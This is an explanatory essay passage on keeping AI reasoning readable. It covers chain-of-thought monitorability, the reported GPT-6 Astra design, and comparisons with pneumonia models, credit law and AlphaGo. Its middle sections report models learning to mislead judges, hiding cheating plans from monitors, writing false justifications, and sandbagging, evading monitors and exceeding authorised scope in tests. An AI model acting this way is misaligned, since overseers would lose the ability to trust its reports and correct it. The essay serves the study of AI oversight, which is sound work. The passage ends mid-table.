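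Wen's team replied, in a section of Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that shortened texts are common in practice and that real judges often lack the time to read a long source. Chandna and colleagues are more convincing about ordinary training, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. But the reply does apply to an overseer who can't follow the work she is judging. A model can gain her approval only by sounding right, as it would with a judge who never saw the story. Even then, the model may not become less accurate. When Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model the shortened stories, its accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as its reward rose.

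Other work suggests the general worry does not depend on Wen's experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of replies rated perfect to more than 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing chatbots' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a model can supply without being right.

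An important feature of Kirchner's game is that the helpful prover is rewarded for being convincing only when its answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding convincingness alone. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but the judges showed no significant improvement, though this result comes from the same flawed pilot. Known answers therefore seem to be what stops a model from learning to look clear without being clear. On problems that nobody can solve, developers would have to hope that the habit of being clear carries over from problems with known answers. That may be difficult, since the obfuscated arguments Barnes and Christiano found can hide a flaw even from the debater who wrote them.

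### Why recent models are hard to read

A model's answers can become hard to follow even if developers didn't train it to mislead people. An overseer who has to read a sentence three times will check fewer sentences. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined nine recent models for features that earlier research had linked to difficult reading. A model might write, "The new rota eats the depot handover delay the early vans cause." This sentence gives "eats" an inanimate subject, stacks three nouns in "depot handover delay" and leaves out the optional "that" before "the early vans". It would be easier to read as "The new rota removes the delay that the early vans cause when shifts change at the depot."

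All nine models used rare word combinations more often than human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. In conversation, most also strung more nouns together and put more distance between words that belong together. Clark and colleagues then translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back to get the same content in different words. The hard constructions mostly became less common, so an easier wording was usually available. Machine translation tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones and may lose some of the meaning, but the result suggests that a translator could make many answers easier to read without losing much.

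Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and code while discouraging length. To test part of this explanation, they trained a small model to turn lists of facts into sentences and penalised it for long replies. It learned to prefer the shorter of two equivalent phrasings and began to drop "that" from constructions it had not practised. The habit spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only when nothing in the training held the model close to its original style. The test shows that a length penalty can produce some of these features, but it doesn't establish that one did so in the nine models. Compression also can't be the whole explanation, because the output of Kirchner's prover became unreadable by growing longer.

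It is also uncertain how much harder the prose is to read. Clark and colleagues measured comprehension only indirectly, by counting features of English text. In Spanish, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found only a modest difference, with models averaging 40.3 on a reading-ease scale and human experts 45.2 on the same legal questions. Academic writing shows a larger change. In *Easy is Overrated*, Newport describes a task force at the journal *Organization Science* that found the reading ease of submissions fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Authors' use of AI grew sharply over the same period, though that alone doesn't prove AI caused the decline.

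The trend may be reversible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of Clark and colleagues' 21 comparisons. In eight of them, the difference was too large to explain by sampling error.

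## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

The delivery company's manager needs to see the planner's own reasoning, because a translator's account may not give the planner's real reasons. Many current models write down some of their reasoning in a chain of thought. Monitorability is how well someone reading that text can tell what the model is doing or intends to do. Under this version of the comprehensibility ceiling, a developer gives up any capability that would come from reasoning people cannot read.

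Tamera Lanham proposed something close to this in 2022, under the name "externalized reasoning oversight". If a language model reasoned in text, people could inspect the reasoning and reject an answer that rested on deception, even if the answer itself looked fine. The idea became more practical in 2024, when OpenAI began training models to write out their reasoning before answering. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should try to preserve the ability to read that reasoning. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who wrote as individuals.

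### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information through a fixed stack of layers. In the usual design, the Transformer, information moves only upwards through the stack, so a model with L layers can carry out at most L steps that each depend on the one before. The model then adds the chosen token to its input and starts again at the bottom. If it writes n tokens, it can carry out a chain of up to about n × L steps, but any chain longer than L has to pass through the text.

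For a model with 100 layers, writing 1,000 tokens raises the limit from 100 steps to 100,000. Suppose the delivery planner moves a parcel to another driver's round. That puts the driver over her hours, so another parcel has to move, and so on through 40 vans. The planner may work out the first few consequences within its layers, but it will probably have to write down its progress to follow all 40.

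Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They expect it to apply to many of the most serious dangers, because a model would need a lot of planning to sabotage its developer's work or copy itself to outside computers without anyone noticing. Models also tend to think out loud when they don't need to. A monitor can use that tendency, but training could remove it.

If a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the text must contain something the model uses, but people might still be unable to understand it. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn language from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do. However, a model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. Some dangerous actions may also require little reasoning.

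The chain of thought can also reveal more than the answer. Developers train answers to look helpful and harmless, but when they use RL on final results alone, they don't score the chain of thought, so the model gets no reward for making it look innocent. Models that were about to cheat have often written that they would do so in their chain of thought. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, much of what people later learned came from chains of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

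### What a developer gives up

Keeping a model's reasoning readable most clearly means giving up latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate results as internal numbers instead of text. The press calls this "neuralese". A token conveys only one choice from a fixed vocabulary, while the numbers inside the network can hold far more detail, so a model that skips the words might think faster and further. Researchers have built experimental models that do this. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might never need to put a thought into words.

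Developers can also keep reasoning readable by using a smaller model that writes more. OpenAI studied this tradeoff in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025). The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of runs with misbehavior that it flags by the share of runs without misbehavior that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of the first group and leaves 90% of the second unflagged scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, because the second share is 0.

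According to Inc. Russia, the research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. In an invented example, the stronger model uses 10 units of computing per token and solves a scheduling problem in 2,000 tokens, while the smaller one uses 4 units per token and needs 8,000 tokens. The smaller model therefore uses 32,000 units instead of 20,000, or 60% more, to produce an equally good schedule, and it probably takes longer.

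That is a small burden for one depot but a large one for a developer that answers millions of requests. The loss is greater when a problem is so hard that only the strongest model can solve it. No smaller model can then catch up by writing more, so the developer has to give up the solution.

Korbak and colleagues did not ask developers to pay these costs whatever they came to. They asked them to:

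- develop good tests of monitorability,
- publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and
- weigh those results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

A developer might, for example, go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. If it chose a design whose reasoning people couldn't monitor, it would record the decision in the system card. Korbak and colleagues also allowed that a developer might reasonably accept slightly lower monitorability to get a much better-behaved model. Their proposal is therefore a ceiling that developers may lift if they state a reason.

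OpenAI adopted part of this in April 2026, when it released many of its monitorability tests for other developers to use and added results to the system cards of several older models.

### Why scoring the thoughts can backfire

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that if a model is penalised during training when a monitor catches it planning to cheat, it can learn to leave the plan out of its written reasoning and cheat anyway.

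Suppose honest work earns the planner a reward of 0.6 and cheating earns it 1, and the developer subtracts 1 whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating. Training now discourages open cheating, which earns 0, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1, more than honest work. The penalty helps only if the planner can't cheat without writing about it, or if it happens to find honest work first and sticks with it.

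Google measured the effect of letting a scorer see a model's chain of thought in a small training run that wasn't used for any of its released models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. When the scorer could see the chain of thought, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end, though it still mentioned nearly two thirds of them. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the chain of thought, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the scoring caused the change.

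This conflicts with process-based supervision, which rewards sound steps. If the steps are the model's private notes, rewarding those that look sound teaches the model to write notes that look sound, and they become worse evidence of what it is doing. Similarly, a mathematics student who knows the examiner will mark her rough work will write it more neatly, and may do the real work elsewhere.

A developer could score only the steps the model submits and leave the notes alone. That would preserve the notes but give up the chance to correct bad reasoning where it happens. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of process supervision could greatly improve a model's behaviour by acting on its reasoning, so they oppose an unconditional ban on such supervision. Until somebody shows such an improvement, the case for leaving the notes unscored seems stronger,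 because a developer who spoils the notes may not be able to tell by reading them.

It is difficult to keep training from influencing a model's reasoning notes at all. The same network writes the notes and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the notes. Developers may also use the notes to find hacks and then repair the training tasks that allowed them. If they do this over many training runs, the surviving hacks will tend to be ones that models don't write about.

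Developers can also score a model's chain of thought by mistake. In some of OpenAI's training runs, the AI graders that helped set the reward could see the chain of thought when they shouldn't have. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this had done little damage. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

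A newer proposal would reward the notes without asking whether they look good. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the output before reading the notes minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(notes; output) = H(output) − H(output | notes).

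Suppose the planner produces the plain schedule half the time and the opaque one half the time. A reader who knows only this has 1 bit of uncertainty about which is coming. If the notes always reveal the answer, they remove that uncertainty and are worth 1 bit. If the planner writes the same bland paragraph before both schedules, the notes are worth 0 bits. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's opinion, so the planner can't raise it simply by writing notes that sound innocent.

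Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose notes had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The result is promising, but notes can predict an output without giving the reason for it. For example, the note "choose the second depot" predicts the choice but doesn't help a reader judge it. A private code would also satisfy the formula, so the method still depends on the model's tendency to write in ordinary language.

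### How much the text leaves out

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two measures for chains of thought in October 2025. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They had a language model rate chains of thought on both, and several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. These scores are stronger evidence that people can read the text than that it accurately reports the model's reasoning.

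Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned the hints. Among the cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications and didn't mention the hints.

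These figures may make the text look less useful than it is. Exame also reports a study by Zaman and Srivastava, published in July 2026, which found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. A model can also use a hint without taking notes, so the experiment mostly tests how readily it writes things down. It doesn't show how much a model could leave out of a long plan that it needs notes to carry out.

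More capable models may not produce more revealing written reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined models trained by RL on problems whose answers a program can check, and found that monitorability was only weakly related to capability. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's written reasoning becomes more trustworthy as its test scores rise, and have to measure monitorability separately.

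The monitor can fail too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. Nobody has explained why, though the reasoning may have included a plausible excuse for each action that the monitor accepted. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records. AISI also warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In other tests, reading the chain of thought exposed problems that the actions alone did not, so the result doesn't mean that monitors should ignore it.

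### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a practical test of these arguments. On 1 September 2026, two days before its release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique called recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development.

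In a model with recurrent depth, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one before the model writes its next token. If a stack of L layers runs r times, the model can reason for up to r × L steps without writing text, instead of L. Understanding AI suggests that 100 layers run twice may reason nearly as well as 200 layers while using less memory. The design therefore costs less to run for a given level of ability, and it reduces the model's need to write notes.

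Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a red line in *Red Alert* (2026). Other critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. According to Fortune (2026), several experts feared that rivals would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

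Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors in 2025, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence, but said the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 could perform, say, 100 steps between tokens, Astra could perform at most 200, so it would still have to write a lot down to solve a problem that takes 10,000 steps.

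That is a fair reply to the claim that Astra thinks in neuralese, but a doubling can still matter for problems just beyond the old limit. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 10% of some set of tasks that way, Astra would solve about 49%. The test doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the reported design, because a more capable model may also do more within each layer.

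OpenAI's own documents confirm, independently of the anonymous source, that monitoring had become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It says Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what it wrote. The overview doesn't mention recurrent depth. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, adds that monitorability was lower than Sol's for most output lengths, so shorter notes probably don't fully explain the decrease.

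OpenAI's models abruptly gained control over their notes. In March 2026, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, arguing that a model that can't change its notes on request probably can't tidy them up for a monitor either. In the Astra tests, OpenAI told models to make various changes to their notes while they worked on a problem. For notes of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026).

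Astra may not have been the first model with this ability. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on the same kind of test than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

A model may be able to evade monitoring without being inclined to, and OpenAI tested monitoring both with and without an incentive to evade it. When told to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tasks. In some successful simulated attacks, it acted without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and suggested that the risk might largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument from necessity, but as models improve, they can do more tasks with little reasoning.

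OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging and may well reflect better training, but a fall in flags is harder to interpret when monitors can see less, because flags would also fall if a model misbehaved just as often but revealed less.

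The notes were still useful. AISI found that Astra exceeded its authorised scope in simulated security tests more often than Sol, and that it often recognised the task's limits in its reasoning before exceeding them. A monitor reading those notes would have been clearly warned. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, acknowledges that monitoring still does some good but predicts that it will very likely stop serving its present purpose within a year.

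In response, OpenAI said it would monitor all of Astra's activity inside the company, including the chain of thought, and require the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. It also added monitoring wherever outside customers let Astra use tools, which it said took significant computing power. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major RL run. Its guidelines included hiding the chain of thought from automated graders (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, 2026) and running live monitors that can pause a run and alert someone on call. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear power.

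Most of these measures help a developer use the readability that remains. Only the rule about graders protects the notes themselves. None of these measures required OpenAI to give up an efficient design because it made reasoning harder to read.

### Proposals for a binding limit

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on the 2025 position paper. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this account, and Korbak said he believed the company had fired him for warning about the loss of monitorability. Understanding AI argues that OpenAI's remaining employees have good reason to doubt its assurance that they have nothing to worry about.

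In an open letter, the three made a firmer request than the one in the position paper. They wrote that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, those companies should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. This would rule out a more heavily looped successor to Astra unless the developer had another safeguard to replace the notes. It might rule out much more, because a model's design is not the only thing that can reduce monitorability.

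In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does a better base model (the network before developers train it to reason). They also found that RL and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. Their two measures are only indirect evidence, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Still, if ordinary progress makes chains of thought less revealing, developers can't keep them revealing just by avoiding neuralese. They would also have to limit how capable the base model becomes.

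Pachocki proposed such a limit on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity level that none of them will go below until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a specified milestone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as one example of such a milestone.

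Perplexity doesn't count the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Pachocki lists this as a weakness, but it could be an advantage for a comprehensibility ceiling. A limit on how low perplexity can go would restrain what a model can work out silently while leaving developers free to improve what it can do by writing more. It wouldn't restrain recurrent depth in the same way, because looping could add silent reasoning that perplexity only partly reflects, so developers would need a separate rule about architecture.

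On 30 November, three months after releasing a less monitorable flagship model, OpenAI officially endorsed the idea. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. Under the proposal, the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability. This is close to a comprehensibility ceiling for the whole industry.

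The limit remains a proposal. OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that caution has already hurt it commercially. A developer that accepted the limit alone could lose customers to competitors selling cheaper or stronger models. Meanwhile the trend has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, although monitors that saw both the model's notes and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

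## When understanding is worth its cost: pneumonia, credit, Go and machine proofs

Whether developers should accept a limit like the one OpenAI endorsed depends partly on what people would lose by it. Cases from medicine, lending, games and mathematics give some idea of that loss. They support different conclusions about the limit, mainly because people could trust the measured outcome in only some of them.

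People can rely on a good measured result without understanding the system if the result captures what they want, the test conditions match those in which they will use the system, and they can tolerate the failures that occur during testing. A month's trial of the delivery company's opaque schedule would measure fuel and wages reasonably well. It would reveal little about the effects of postponed brake inspections, which might not cause an accident until the following year.

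### Pneumonia: the right answer to the wrong question

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to identify which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them to hospital and treat the others at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues built eight kinds of model from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others, 11% of whom had died (*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, 1997). The models could use 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate and blood acidity.

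The study compared the models by error rate, the share of predicted survivors who had actually died. Among the tenth of patients each model rated safest, about 435 people, only one or two had died. For larger groups, up to 60% of the patients, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. None differed significantly from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors. The neural network had about 600 adjustable numbers, while the smallest model had ten and could have been printed on a card. One point is a fairly large gap when error rates are around 2%, but Cooper and colleagues calculated that it would take hundreds of thousands of patients, on average, to establish which models were really better.

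On another of the project's datasets, the neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the dataset that Cooper's team used, the network was ahead by only about 0.02. The project decided against using the network on patients despite its lead.

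The reason was that one of the readable models had learned a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. This was true in the records. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept their death rate low.

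Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die in intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts 5%, and a test on more records from the same hospital confirms it. A doctor who corrects the prediction to 20% will lower the model's test score. Caruana made this point in his slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022). The uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what happens to patients under their usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without intensive care.

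Cooper's team had openly stated their weak assumption. Their predictions were useful only if a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital was also very unlikely to die at home. Testing this by sending patients home at random would have been unethical, so they proposed giving the model to some doctors and not to others, and comparing how the patients did. That would have measured the right outcome, but a fault like the asthma rule might not have been noticed until a patient died.

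According to Caruana and colleagues, the project could have fixed how the network handled asthma, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatics. The researchers worried that they could not know what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to send them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it.

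### How much accuracy the readable model gave up

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on the same patients. It calculates p, the probability of death, from

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one fact about the patient raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. A doctor can look at each curve separately. Each point a curve adds multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which would raise an 11% risk to about 25%.

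The team also tried the model on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost both combine many decision trees, which makes them hard to read.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
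| Curves for single facts | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves for single facts and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model was the best of the five on pneumonia and practically tied for first on the other problem. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the old network at about 0.86, level with the readable model. So the 1990s project gave up predictive performance to have a model it could read, as much as 0.09 on one dataset, while its successors got a readable model on the other dataset with almost no loss.

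The new model had learned the asthma rule too, but the team could delete or redraw that curve. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, probably for the same reason. Caruana's later talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says that the old network had probably learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. The researchers had rightly suspected that there were other problems, but they didn't know about these because the rule-based model that revealed the asthma problem had no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

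Reading the model helped because its readers knew some medicine. They could tell that the asthma curve was wrong, but they were less sure about a small jump in risk at age 86, which might reflect how doctors treat very old patients or might be an accident of the data. The model for hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest for each of three patients, and I suspect few hospitals would go through all 4,000.

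### Rudin's case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that people who make serious decisions in medicine and criminal justice should start with models they can read. The common alternative is to train an opaque model and add a method that explains its predictions. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model. It is false wherever its predictions differ from the original's, and if they never differed, the opaque model would be unnecessary. A hospital could receive a sensible explanation for each patient and still not find out how the model treats pregnant women.

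*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque model. It recommends always trying to build a readable model that is just as accurate, and says most people never try. Cooper's results suggest why trying might succeed. When eight very different methods do about equally well on the same data, there are evidently many good models, and it would be surprising if none of them were simple.

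An obvious objection to the claim that readable models sacrifice no accuracy is that the neural network scored 0.86 on the pneumonia data and logistic regression scored 0.77. Better readable methods arrived later, but a hospital in 1995 had to choose between the models it had. A less accurate model also harms patients, because it sends home people whom a better one would have admitted. The claim is partly a prediction about what researchers will manage to build, so it is no help to a hospital choosing a model in the meantime.

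The argument also works best when each input means something to a person, as asthma does to a doctor but the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray does not. Rudin still thinks readable models could replace opaque ones in several fields, including computer vision. Language models are a harder case because nobody has built a readable model that can do most of what they do, so there is no readable model's score to compare with theirs.

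Her objection to explanations applies to language models better than her claim about accuracy does. The translator that rewrites a solver's answer, for example, can give good reasons that played no part in finding it. A hospital could also follow her advice indirectly by asking a language model to help design a table of risk factors, having its doctors review the table, and then using only the table. The language model would still be opaque, but it would no longer be making decisions about patients.

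### Credit refusals: a ceiling in law

US law already applies something like a comprehensibility ceiling to lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must be able to tell the applicant the specific reasons. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed in 2022 that this applies even if a complex algorithm made the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes a sample credit refusal notice with a checklist of common reasons. In 2023 it said that lenders could rely on the checklist only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the main reasons for the refusal, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). A lender that refused someone mainly because of where they shop could not tick "insufficient income"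 just because it was the closest option on the list.

The rule bars a lender from refusing people for reasons it can't identify. It doesn't ban any type of model, or require the lender to publish its model or understand all of it. On a simple scorecard the reasons are easy to find. If an applicant falls 15 points short after losing 40 for high card balances and 5 for a recent house move, the card balances are the principal reason. An opaque model might refuse the same person because of some combination of 30 facts, none of which would have changed the decision alone. Software can estimate how much each fact contributed, but different programs may give different estimates, so the reasons the applicant gets would depend on which program the lender used.

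It is unclear how much accuracy lenders have given up. FairPlay, a company that sells fairness software to lenders, suggested that the rule could deter lenders from using variables too complicated to turn into a clear reason. This is a guess, and FairPlay has a commercial interest in the matter. A lender could also keep the complicated model and buy a program to explain it.

Asking a credit model for reasons is justified because repayment is a poor measure of its decisions. A lender learns only whether the people it accepted repaid, so if its model wrongly refuses everyone in some trade, repayment records will never show the mistake. A model can also predict repayment well by using information the law forbids. Requiring reasons will catch only some of this, as suggested by MONA's loan experiment, where the agent conveyed an applicant's nationality in a summary that never mentioned it. But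 a stated reason is still useful to the applicant, who may notice that the debt on her file belongs to someone with the same name.

The CFPB withdrew its 2022 statement on algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*, on 12 May 2025. Steptoe's *CFPB withdraws guidance on immigrant fair lending* says that many of the documents withdrawn that month interpreted the Act or Regulation B, which implements it. Lenders must still give specific reasons in 2026, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, and the circular only explained it. The bureau amended its rules under the Act in April 2026, but the changes described in WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* concern lending programmes for special social needs.

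National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau restated the duty in May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". Its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that the article may be describing that one by mistake. If so, the ceiling is still law, but lenders have less official guidance on how it applies to an AI model.

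### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in Seoul. Go players place stones on a grid to surround territory. By convention, stones on the third line from the edge secure territory and stones on the fourth build influence over the centre. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, next to one of Lee's on the fourth. This seemed to give Lee a lot of territory along the side, and commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played the move about once in 10,000 games.

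AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the move exceptionally strong and say people still discuss it as an example of superhuman knowledge.

The experts judged by rules of thumb about what usually wins, while AlphaGo had trained by playing against itself and counting actual wins, a count that the rules of Go make exact. But one win doesn't prove that a particular move was good. In the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move, and AlphaGo replied with a series of odd, bad moves and lost. A spectator who had learned from the second game to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have been wrong in the fourth. The results are trustworthy over many games, and because losing at Go hurts nobody, DeepMind could play as many as it liked.

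An overseer who allowed only moves she understood would have vetoed move 37. AlphaGo might still have won, since it presumably had other good moves. Requiring approval for each move during training would have done more harm, because AlphaGo would have had little chance to develop ideas that experts thought were wrong. MONA's developers admit that their method would probably have missed move 37. Human players would also have had less to learn from AlphaGo.

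### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut's team tested whether people can catch up with such a system. They looked for ideas that the chess program AlphaZero used and people didn't.

When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares possible continuations. At each step t, let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal numbers along the continuation it chose, and z⁻ₜ the numbers along one it rejected. The team looked for a direction v in those numbers that solves

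minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The constraint makes v measure something at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps v simple. The team treats each v as a candidate concept and finds puzzles that illustrate it by looking for other positions where the same inequality holds.

Most candidates weren't useful. Some were ideas that people already had, and others applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the team took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in a concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did, which left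 about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying a new set of puzzles. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
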